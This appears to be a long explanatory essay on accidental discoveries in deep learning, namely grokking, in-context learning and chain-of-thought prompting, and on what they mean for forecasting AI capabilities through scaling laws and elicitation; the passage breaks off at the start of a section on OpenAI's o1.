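# Accidental discoveries in deep learning and what they mean for forecasting AI capabilities

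## What is an accidental discovery, and what is a capability forecast?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, large webs of adjustable numbers, on examples. Researchers made several of its better-known findings while looking for something else. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) describes one case at OpenAI, where a small network had memorised its practice sums but kept failing on new ones. A researcher went on vacation and forgot to switch it off, and as the network went on training, it suddenly began to get the new sums right. The team named this delayed improvement grokking.

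Companies, governments and safety researchers plan around forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and many of those forecasts extrapolate from past measurements. These forecasts may be less reliable if important findings can come from accidents, such as someone forgetting to stop a training run. Whether they are depends largely on what counts as an accident and what exactly is being forecast.

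### Accidents and sagacity

A happy accident in research is usually called serendipity. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in a letter of 28 January 1754, reprinted in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016). He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. One prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye has passed along the road, because the grass has been eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. He comes across the grass by accident, but needs sagacity to see what it means. Walpole adds that finding something you were looking for does not count as serendipity.

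That rule excludes a lot. Robert Merton, the sociologist who brought the word into the social sciences in the 1940s, cared less about what the researcher had wanted than about what the finding led to. *Serendipity and its study* (Foster and Ellis, 2014) quotes at length his 1948 definition, in which an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" gives rise to a new theory or extends an old one. An observation is unanticipated if it comes from a test of one idea but bears on another, anomalous if it fits badly with accepted theory or known facts, and strategic if it has implications beyond the case at hand.

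Roberts later kept Walpole's rule and coined "pseudoserendipity" for the cases it excludes, in which people find what they were looking for, but only because of an accident. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) discusses the term alongside rival definitions. Foster and Ellis report one classification that puts even penicillin, the stock example of a lucky find, under pseudoserendipity.

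*Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2017) sorts supposedly serendipitous discoveries by whether the researcher had a definite problem in mind and by what sort of problem the finding solved. Ohid Yaqub, who studies research policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and built a database of more than a hundred such discoveries.

Researchers working on a definite problem may find the solution to a different one, which Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity. In 1943 an explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas, and investigators trying to find out whether it was an enemy bombing noticed that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling. That suggested a treatment for cancers in which the body makes too many white cells. Researchers may also solve their original problem in an unexpected way, which is Mertonian serendipity. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber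 withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and discovered vulcanisation.

Other researchers are not looking for anything in particular. When they happen to solve a problem that people already have, Yaqub calls it Bushian serendipity, after the American science administrator Vannevar Bush. Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to the compound now sold as saccharin. In Stephanian serendipity, named after Paula Stephan, researchers find a solution before they know of a problem it solves. Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that the broken pieces held together because a dried film on the inside had stuck to them. He later learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents, and used what he had seen to develop safety glass.

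The borders between these types are blurry, as Yaqub admits. Fahlberg worked in a programme set up by a sugar import company, which makes his search look less aimless. Grokking is also hard to classify. If the OpenAI team was exploring how a network learns arithmetic, the case looks Stephanian. If the team wanted a network that could handle unseen sums, it reached that goal by accident when someone forgot to stop a training run, much as Goodyear reached his through an accident with a hot stove.

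The wider sense suits deep learning. In this sense, an accidental discovery is a finding that somebody makes while looking for something else, or through an error or chance event, and whose value somebody recognises. This includes Goodyear's discovery but excludes plain trial and error, which people sometimes also call serendipity. For example, the drug Salvarsan was the 606th preparation that its discoverer tried, and he was looking for that sort of drug all along. The exclusion matters because much deep learning work consists of trying many variants of something and keeping the one that scores best.

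Requiring that somebody recognise the value of a discovery introduces a bias. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024) point out in *Serendipity in Scientific Research* that people tell these stories only when they end well. Presumably many other researchers have left a training run going over a vacation and found nothing useful when they returned.

### Sought, predicted, already there

A finding is accidental if the researchers who made it were not looking for it. It may still have been predictable, and someone may even have predicted it. The ability or other phenomenon they found may also have existed before they noticed it.

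Pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves, show how the answers can differ. Jocelyn Bell noticed an odd trace in the output of a radio telescope, saw it several more times, and followed it up. She was not looking for pulsars, so the first answer is no. The second is yes, because the astronomers Baade and Zwicky had predicted such objects three decades earlier. Yaqub still counts the discovery as serendipitous because the observers did not know of the prediction. Physicists also found the Higgs boson long after it was predicted, but that was not an accident, because they built their search around the prediction. The third answer is yes, because pulsars existed before anyone detected them.

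For grokking, the answers are no, apparently no, and no. When the researcher training the network left for vacation, it could not yet do sums it hadn't seen in training; the extra training produced that ability. Every network of that kind already had the tendency to grok, but a tendency to acquire an ability is different from having it.

A finished AI model may have a late-noticed ability, which is something it can do that nobody has yet tried. The model does not change when somebody first types the right request, whether by accident or in a deliberate search. Because the ability can be discovered long after it first existed, a plot of abilities by discovery date can show a sudden jump that did not happen in the models.

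### How developers make a language model, and how they measure it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network in batches, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained to be useful to people.

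Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), Kaplan's counterpart at OpenAI, emphasizes pretraining. In his view, other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data.

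Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by computing its loss on text kept out of its training. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss on the whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values, and lower is better. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text and, when the average is per token, the same way of splitting that text into tokens.

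What made loss so useful for forecasting is that it falls in a regular way as developers spend more computing power. A scaling law is a formula that somebody has fitted to that fall. The usual form is

L(C) = E + A / C^a

where C is the amount of computation that goes into training, L(C) is the loss to expect, and E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. E is the floor. Text is never fully predictable, since most sentences could go on in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. The second term is the part that more computation can remove: A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

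Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics problems, and called its two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. Their fit for mathematics has a floor of 0.14 and an exponent of 0.17, with C in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day). At a hundredth of a petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of about 0.47. A hundred times more computation lowers it to 0.29, and another hundredfold increase lowers it to 0.21, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same form.

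In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted the loss of language models without a floor, as a power of the computation with an exponent of about 0.05. They didn't believe that text was perfectly predictable, and said that the curve must flatten eventually, but the models of the time were too far from the floor for anyone to estimate it. With this exponent, doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times more computation.

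The same work found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss. With the number of parameters held fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This is encouraging for forecasters, because if many design choices make so little difference, a line fitted to one set of models has some chance of holding for the next.

### Three things people forecast

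The simplest forecast is of a model's loss. Developers train a series of small models, fit E, A and a, and use the fitted equation to predict the loss of a model that is still too expensive to train. This gives the loss for a given amount of computation, but not when anyone will use that much or what the resulting model will be able to do.

A single-ability forecast predicts how well a bigger model will do one task by extending the scores of smaller models. Henighan and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned image-generating models to label photographs and found that labelling improved smoothly with model size. It kept improving even where the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor, so a flattening loss curve need not mean that abilities are flattening too.

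Calendar forecasts plot some measure of overall capability against the date. One current measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Loss can also be plotted this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models against release date. This looks much like a scaling law but is a different sort of claim, because the change over time comes from a mix of bigger budgets, better chips, more data and better methods, not from the date itself.

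An accidental discovery could upset any of these forecasts, but in different ways. A scaling law holds for a particular recipe for building and training models. Suppose somebody stumbles on a trick that reaches the same loss with half the compute. The law then applies as if compute had doubled, and with an exponent of 0.05 the loss comes out 3.4 percent below the forecast, a difference that is easy to miss. To throw a loss forecast badly off, a discovery would have to multiply efficiency many times over or change the exponent itself.

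Many discoveries would not show up in the loss, because they concern what people do with a model after pretraining. Pachocki notes that writing out intermediate steps before answering may improve a model's answers but does not improve its perplexity. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Researchers did not discover reinforcement learning by accident, but an accidental discovery could also raise capability without changing the loss.

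Forecasts of a single ability seem the most likely to be wrong. Small models' scores depend on how people prompt and train them, so a forecast based on those scores can prove far too low if someone later finds a better method. Flat scores can also mislead. Anyone who had extrapolated from the forgotten network's early scores on new sums would have predicted that it would never learn to do them. Forecasters also have no scores to extrapolate from when nobody has thought to test an ability.

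A calendar forecast is more robust to accidental discoveries because past ones have already helped set the slope of its trend line. Further discoveries of similar size and frequency therefore don't invalidate it. But one much larger discovery could raise the whole line, and a faster or slower run of discoveries could change its slope. Either change, if it lasted, would be a trend break. Without one, a calendar forecast can be right about overall capability and still not show which particular ability will come next.

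## How was grokking found, and what explains it?

The story of the forgotten training run goes back to a talk in September 2022, when Alethea Power, who led the OpenAI team, told an audience in San Francisco that "one day, we got lucky", and added that lucky meant "forgetful". Quanta Magazine quotes Power only that far. Its reporter describes the vacation, and the automatic tests that alerted the rest of the team to the network's new accuracy, without quoting Power. Power was probably speaking at a dinner that OpenAI hosted on 14 September. Girl Geek X (2022), which organised the dinner, published a transcript of the evening in which Power's talk is titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again".

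A second account, in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), names the researchers as Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards. According to the article, they wanted to find out how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models could add. The article doesn't mention a vacation or quote either man on the episode.

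The two accounts are compatible, since Burda or Edwards may have been the one on vacation. But they leave it unclear whether one person forgot or two, and whether the automatic tests or the returning researchers caught the change first. *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), a Welch Labs video about grokking, reports that its maker could not reach the team to ask. It seems safe to say that somebody at OpenAI let training run far longer than planned, and that the result surprised the people who had started it. If MIT Technology Review describes their aim correctly, the case is closer to Goodyear's accident with the hot stove than to aimless exploration.

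### The experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, then repeatedly produced the effect on purpose. Most of their tasks used arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12, so 60 + 50 gives 13 (110 − 97). For each of a dozen operations, including addition, division and some polynomials, they wrote out the full table of equations, trained a network on part of it and tested the network on the rest. They compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

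The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the best-known run, the operation was division and the network trained on half of the table, or 4,656 of 9,312 equations. It memorised nearly all of them in under 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Between about step 100 and step 100,000, its loss on the unseen equations got worse, which would have been a good reason to stop training.

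The team deliberately raised the limit for this run to a million steps, and switched off a setting called weight decay, to show how late the improvement could come. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. The team used it in most of its other experiments, and on one task it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments the team tried.

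The wait also depended heavily on the amount of training data. On the same task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, each percentage point less data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, five points less data makes the wait five to eight times longer. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared, and scores on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together.

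Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who wasn't involved in the work, raised a concern in MIT Technology Review: "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" Flat scores alone can't show that a model has stopped learning, but training for longer doesn't always lead to generalisation either. On one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised its training data within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

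### Adding on a clock

Power's team noticed that some trained networks had arranged the numbers in a circle. A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's calculations from its weights.) They trained an even simpler, one-layer transformer on 30 percent of all additions modulo 113.

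The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the highest score wins. To compute the scores, it begins by turning each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number, which Nanda and colleagues call a frequency. Counting up by 113 therefore brings the angle back to where it started. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which together fix a point on a circle.

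It then combines the two angles with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Everything on the right comes from a and b separately, and everything on the left depends only on their sum. What remains is to check that sum against every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

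A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. Here that happens only if c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock, for example, with 12 hours and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 11 sits at 330 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees. Their cosines are 0.87 and 0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and 0.87. The two identities then give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The candidate c = 1 scores 1, because a + b − c is 12, a full turn. For c = 2, a + b − c is 11 and the score is 0.87, and for c = 7, on the opposite side of the clock, the score is −1. Since c = 1 has the highest score, the answer to 11 + 2 is 1.

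The nearest wrong answer's score of 0.87 is close to the right answer's 1, and on a clock with 113 hours it would be 0.998. To widen the gap, the network uses several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. Suppose the 12-hour clock has another hand with k = 5, which moves 150 degrees for each hour. The right answer now scores 1 + 1 = 2, while c = 2 scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

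To test this explanation, they removed everything from the network's final scores except the five frequencies, and its loss fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the part of the network's internal activity that carried those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer the same probability. These results are strong evidence for the explanation in the network they studied, but they don't show that every network that groks adds this way. A team at MIT later trained many networks on the same kind of sum and, as Quanta Magazine reports, found that only about 40 percent used the clock method or a related one the team called the pizza method. The team couldn't decipher the rest.

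### What grows while the scores stay flat

After identifying the five frequencies that the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues tracked them through its training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only those frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has merely memorised the sums, and rises as the network comes to rely on the general method.

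For the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorised answers. Excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. From then until about pass 9,400, ordinary loss was flat on both the seen and the unseen sums. But excluded loss was rising and restricted loss had begun to fall, so the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the clock method. Its performance on unseen sums improved suddenly only after that, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it shed what it had memorised.

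It's a little odd that the network had a working method for thousands of passes and still failed the test. Presumably the memorised part produced nonsense for sums outside the training data, and this outweighed the right answer until weight decay had removed the memorised part.

Weight decay also seems to be why the general method replaces memorisation. By the end of memorisation the network gets nearly every training sum right, so the examples barely change the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Memorising takes a lot of weight because the network has to store something for each sum separately, while the clock method covers all of the sums with the same few waves. Each small shift from memorising to the clock method lets the weights shrink without making the training answers worse, so the shifts add up. The sum of the squared weights fell steadily while the general method was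 forming, then sharply in the last phase.

Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure toward simpler solutions. This seems to conflict with the million-step division run, which grokked without weight decay. They mention one possible explanation, which is that quirks of the training algorithm can indirectly have much the same effect as weight decay. That would fit with how long the division run took.

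In 2023, Varma and colleagues put the idea of two competing solutions to a harder test by using it to predict effects that nobody had reported. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too small a share of the data. They then found this effect in experiments, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts in a review of the field.

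Such measures are of limited use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss only after they had reverse-engineered the trained network. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Turning grokking on and off

If grokking depends on the size of the weights, changing their size should control it. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that this can both induce and suppress grokking.

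They start from the observation that a network with large weights can fit its training examples in a great many ways, most of which are useless for new examples. Networks that generalise well tend to have weights of a certain middling size, which they call w_c. A network that starts out much larger than this quickly finds one of the useless solutions nearby and gets stuck. Weight decay then has to drag it back. With decay of strength γ, weights of initial size w₀ shrink as

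w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt)

and reach w_c after a time

t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait. In modular addition this held roughly over two orders of magnitude.

Networks trained on handwritten digits normally show no grokking. Liu and colleagues produced it by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the network's initial weights by a constant. They did much the same with film reviews. A network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps but only started improving on new ones after about 1,000, though the jump was much gentler than in arithmetic. They also almost eliminated grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition by holding its weights at a fixed size, slightly smaller than normal, so that accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together.

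Liu and colleagues think arithmetic groks without any tampering, while digit recognition doesn't, because a network gains much more on arithmetic from finding a good internal arrangement of its inputs. With a poor arrangement, a network still gets about 95 percent of digits right, but it does no better than chance on modular addition, where a good arrangement gives perfect accuracy. That would make the arithmetic tasks that Power's team happened to be working on an extreme case.

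Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other simpler methods, and induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the data. They suggest it may occur wherever a search for solutions trades off complexity against error.

### Does it happen in language models?

The explanation so far gives some reason to doubt that grokking happens in large language models. Developers usually run a model through its pretraining text about once, which leaves little room for memorising by repetition. The text is also plentiful, and in the arithmetic experiments the delay disappeared when there was plenty of data. Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models when they wrote *Omnigrok*.

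Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Using ten published copies of the model from different points in its pretraining, they measured the loss on samples of the training text and then, after light fine-tuning, the scores on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They report "local" grokking, with no single moment at which the whole model grokked. The loss levelled off at different times for different groups of text, and the model improved on related benchmark questions some time later. This lag was longer for groups that levelled off later.

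This is a much looser sense of "grokking". In the original experiments, the seen and unseen examples were sums of the same kind, and the network trained on the seen ones thousands of times. Li and colleagues compare loss on web text with scores on benchmark questions. These are different things, so they might well improve at different times for ordinary reasons. They also group the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group will show a jump at about that point almost automatically.

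OLMoE sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. Their other, more interesting finding is that the routes different texts took became more alike even after the loss on those texts had stopped falling. This change closely tracked benchmark scores. It is a correlation in one model, so it is much weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues' work on the clock, but it suggests that a model can change in ways that matter while its loss on particular texts stays flat.

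The 2026 literature has advanced this only a little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that developers who run short of good text could keep training on what they have until the model groks. This would be closer to the original conditions, because the model would see limited data many times. But the suggestion extrapolates from small arithmetic tasks, some of which models never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have shown hidden progress measures to work most completely.

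Researchers found grokking because they forgot to stop a training run. They had no reason to expect the effect, and would have stopped the run if they had remembered. Another team would probably have found it before long, since the experiment fits on a single graphics processor and the effect turns up reliably. The explanation owes more to deliberate work, although Nanda, in *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, describes even the choice of problem as "(semi-accidentally)" a good one. Researchers can now say why the delay happens and which settings lengthen or remove it.

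## How were in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning noticed?

In grokking, a network gained an ability through extra training, but people have also discovered abilities in language models whose training was already over. One is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), with no change to the model's weights. Another is writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before answering. The researchers who demonstrated in-context learning had predicted it, even though both abilities have a reputation as surprises. Apparently nobody had predicted chain of thought, which came from people playing with a finished model.

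### The speculation behind GPT-2

In 2019 the usual way to make a language model translate or answer questions was to fine-tune it on thousands of examples of that task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argued that fine-tuning might be unnecessary, because ordinary web pages contain many tasks along with their solutions. One page in the training data quotes a French sentence, adds "which translates as", and gives the English. To predict the English words well, a model has to be able to translate.

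They also put the idea formally. Learning one task means estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system that does many tasks has to take the task into account as well, so it needs to estimate

p(output | input, task)

Because words can describe a task, a translation example can be written as a single string of text: an instruction to translate into French, the English sentence, and then the French one. Conventional training would count the model's errors only on the French sentence, while a language model's training counts its errors on the whole string. A model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would therefore also predict the French sentence as well as possible. Real training may not get close to that ideal. In preliminary experiments with a simplified version of the problem, large enough models did learn several tasks this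 way, though much more slowly than with conventional training.

Radford and colleagues speculated that a big enough model would do the same with ordinary text. To test this, they trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages and gave it tasks without any fine-tuning. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end. The hint helped. Without it, the average score on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0. But the summaries still weren't much good, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

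GPT-2's developers expected it to pick up tasks from text, but they were surprised by how little French it needed to learn to translate. They had filtered out pages that weren't in English, and when they searched the training data for French, they found only about 10 megabytes. That was roughly 500 times less than was normally used by systems that learned without paired translations. GPT-2 could still translate a little French after seeing some example pairs in its prompt. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired translations, though the best of them scored 33.5.

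The speculation may have come partly from an accident. Radford and colleagues say they took inspiration from another group's observation that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages, which was presumably not what it was built to do.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the results of prompting "surprising" and predicted in the same passage that they would improve with more compute and data. These statements are compatible, because a result can be surprising even if people were looking for it.

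### Testing the prediction with GPT-3

The next year, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested that prediction in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with a model more than a hundred times larger. They named in-context learning and admitted that it was still weak. GPT-2, for example, had answered only about 4 percent of the questions on the Natural Questions test. But loss was falling smoothly as models grew, and they thought in-context learning might improve in the same way because it depends on a model absorbing many skills into its weights. To find out, they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models for comparison.

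One task was to recover a word after someone had inserted a random symbol or space between each pair of letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". With an instruction but no examples, GPT-3 got 8 percent of the words right. A single example raised this to 45 percent, and a hundred examples to about 67 percent. The weights were the same throughout. Examples mattered much less on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the corresponding scores were 64, 68 and 71 percent. This makes sense, because examples can show a model what sort of answer the user wants, but they can't supply a fact it never learned. On some tasks examples made no difference. GPT-3 recovered words spelled backwards less than 1 percent of the time, however many examples it was given.

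Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. For the word-unscrambling tasks, they thought learning was more likely, though they couldn't confirm it. GPT-3 could rarely do these tasks without examples, and the scrambled words seem too artificial to have appeared often in its training text.

Examples in the prompt can also lower a model's score. For LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the team reformatted the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's score rose from 76 to 86 percent, but the smallest model's fell by almost 20 points, so the best way to prompt a small model may not be the best way to prompt a large one. With only one solved exercise, every model did worse than with none. A researcher who had tried this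 only on small models, or only with one example, would have concluded that it didn't work.

OpenAI's researchers had a reason to expect in-context learning, tested GPT-2 for it, and then built a much larger model partly to see how much it would improve. So the discovery was not accidental, at least at OpenAI, although the researchers did not know how the models did it.

### How a model continues a pattern

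In 2022, researchers at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson traced in-context learning partly to components they called induction heads. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already appeared once in the text.

Suppose the text so far is

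lamp river stone lamp

and the model has to predict the next word. The obvious guess is "river", because "river" followed "lamp" the first time. Getting there takes two heads in different layers. In an earlier layer, one head copies to each position a record of the word just before it, so the position of "river" now carries a record of "lamp". In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "lamp" and compares it with all of these records. The match is at "river", so the head gives most of its attention to that position. It then copies the word it finds there into the prediction, which raises the probability of "river".

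The method doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works just as well on a sequence no one has written before. It also needs two consecutive steps, so an ordinary single-layer transformer can't do it.

Olsson's team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, over the same short period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models had no such jump until the team altered their design so that a single layer could form induction heads. Switching off the induction heads in small trained models removed much of their in-context learning.

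The evidence is weaker for large models, because it is mainly that the two changes happen together. Repeating a sequence is also very different from unscrambling words or translating French. But the researchers found heads in larger models that matched related words as well as identical ones, including some that lined up a sentence with its translation, so matching identical words may be a special case of a more general mechanism.

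Nobody set out to build these heads. Training produced them because text is full of repetition, and a model that can exploit repetition predicts text better. This fits Radford and colleagues' speculation quite well, although they did not specify what the mechanism would be or when in training it would form.

### What GPT-3's users found

Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right but only 29 percent of two-digit multiplications. In these tests the model had to answer straight away.

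Within weeks, users found that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems when asked directly, but could often solve them in a made-up dialogue where they got a character to work through the problem one step at a time. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of OpenAI's paid service and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 in its "Dragon" setting.

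Branwen promoted the finding at the time, so he isn't a neutral witness, but other evidence supports his account. Zachary Robertson's forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* described using dialogue to improve GPT-3's mathematics. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted similar experiments from AI Dungeon, in which GPT-3 broke problems into steps and checked possible answers one by one. By February 2021, researchers writing about prompt design were crediting both of them. The claim that users found the technique well before the best-known academic work seems solid, though it is harder to establish who was first.

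It's also unclear whether this was an accident. AI Dungeon was built for telling stories, so a player who stumbled on arithmetic while using it would fit the definition. But Robertson was trying to get better mathematics out of GPT-3. In the discussion under his post, he says that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he almost gave up several times. His search was closer to the 606 preparations behind Salvarsan than to a forgotten training run. OpenAI hadn't planned the finding, but some of the people who made it were looking for something very like it.

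### Why writing out the steps helps

*NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple model of the benefit. If a problem takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability P, and one mistake ruins everything after it, the chance of a correct answer is

Pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves a five-step problem 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it solves the problem 95 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability per step therefore greatly improves final accuracy, especially on longer problems.

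The problem has the same number of steps whether or not the model writes them down, so writing must make the individual steps more reliable. This is probably because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer at once, all of the steps must fit into the computation for a single token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result while producing later tokens, so the text serves as working memory.

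This doesn't explain why GPT-3 didn't write out its steps anyway. Branwen guesses that it's because people rarely show their working in ordinary text. A model that has learned to continue such text therefore tends to put an answer right after a question, even when it would do better to write out the steps first.

### A lag of eighteen months

OpenAI opened its service to the first outside users in June 2020, so the first reports came about a month after release. The work that made the technique famous came much later. *NN Inner Monologue* lists several rediscoveries in between, including one by EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and one by academics who called the written steps a "scratchpad".

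A team at Google introduced the name "chain of thought" in January 2022, 18 months after the users' reports. The team put a few worked solutions in the prompt and asked the model to solve a new problem the same way. On GSM8K, a collection of primary-school math word problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 17.9 to 58.1 percent.

In May 2022, 22 months after the users' reports, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google showed that the worked solutions weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K.

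Those gains don't show exactly what people were missing in 2020. PaLM did not exist then, and the version of GPT-3 in the second experiment had been trained further to follow instructions. The sentence might have helped the original model much less. But the users' multiplication results came from the original model and already showed that its test scores had understated what it could do.

The lag also depends on what counts as noticing. *NN Inner Monologue* says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely from the start, while some forum commenters later claimed that people who knew about it had kept it from spreading. Both may be partly true, since a trick can be common knowledge in one small community and unknown outside it. But it took a year and a half for somebody to measure it on standard tests and publish the results in a form that the rest of the field took up.

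Chain of thought is the clearest example here of an ability that was noticed late. GPT-3's weights did not change when a user first tried a step-by-step dialogue, whereas the forgotten network had needed more training to gain its ability. What GPT-3's users did is called elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do.

GPT-3's published arithmetic scores would have misled a forecaster in June 2020. *NN Inner Monologue* notes that scores with step-by-step prompting can rise with model size even where scores with direct questions stay flat, so direct questions may understate both a model's ability and how much that ability improves with size.

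### The search that led to o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, without being asked to. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces the idea back over four years, though it reports that many people who tried o1 concluded that models had learned to reason overnight.

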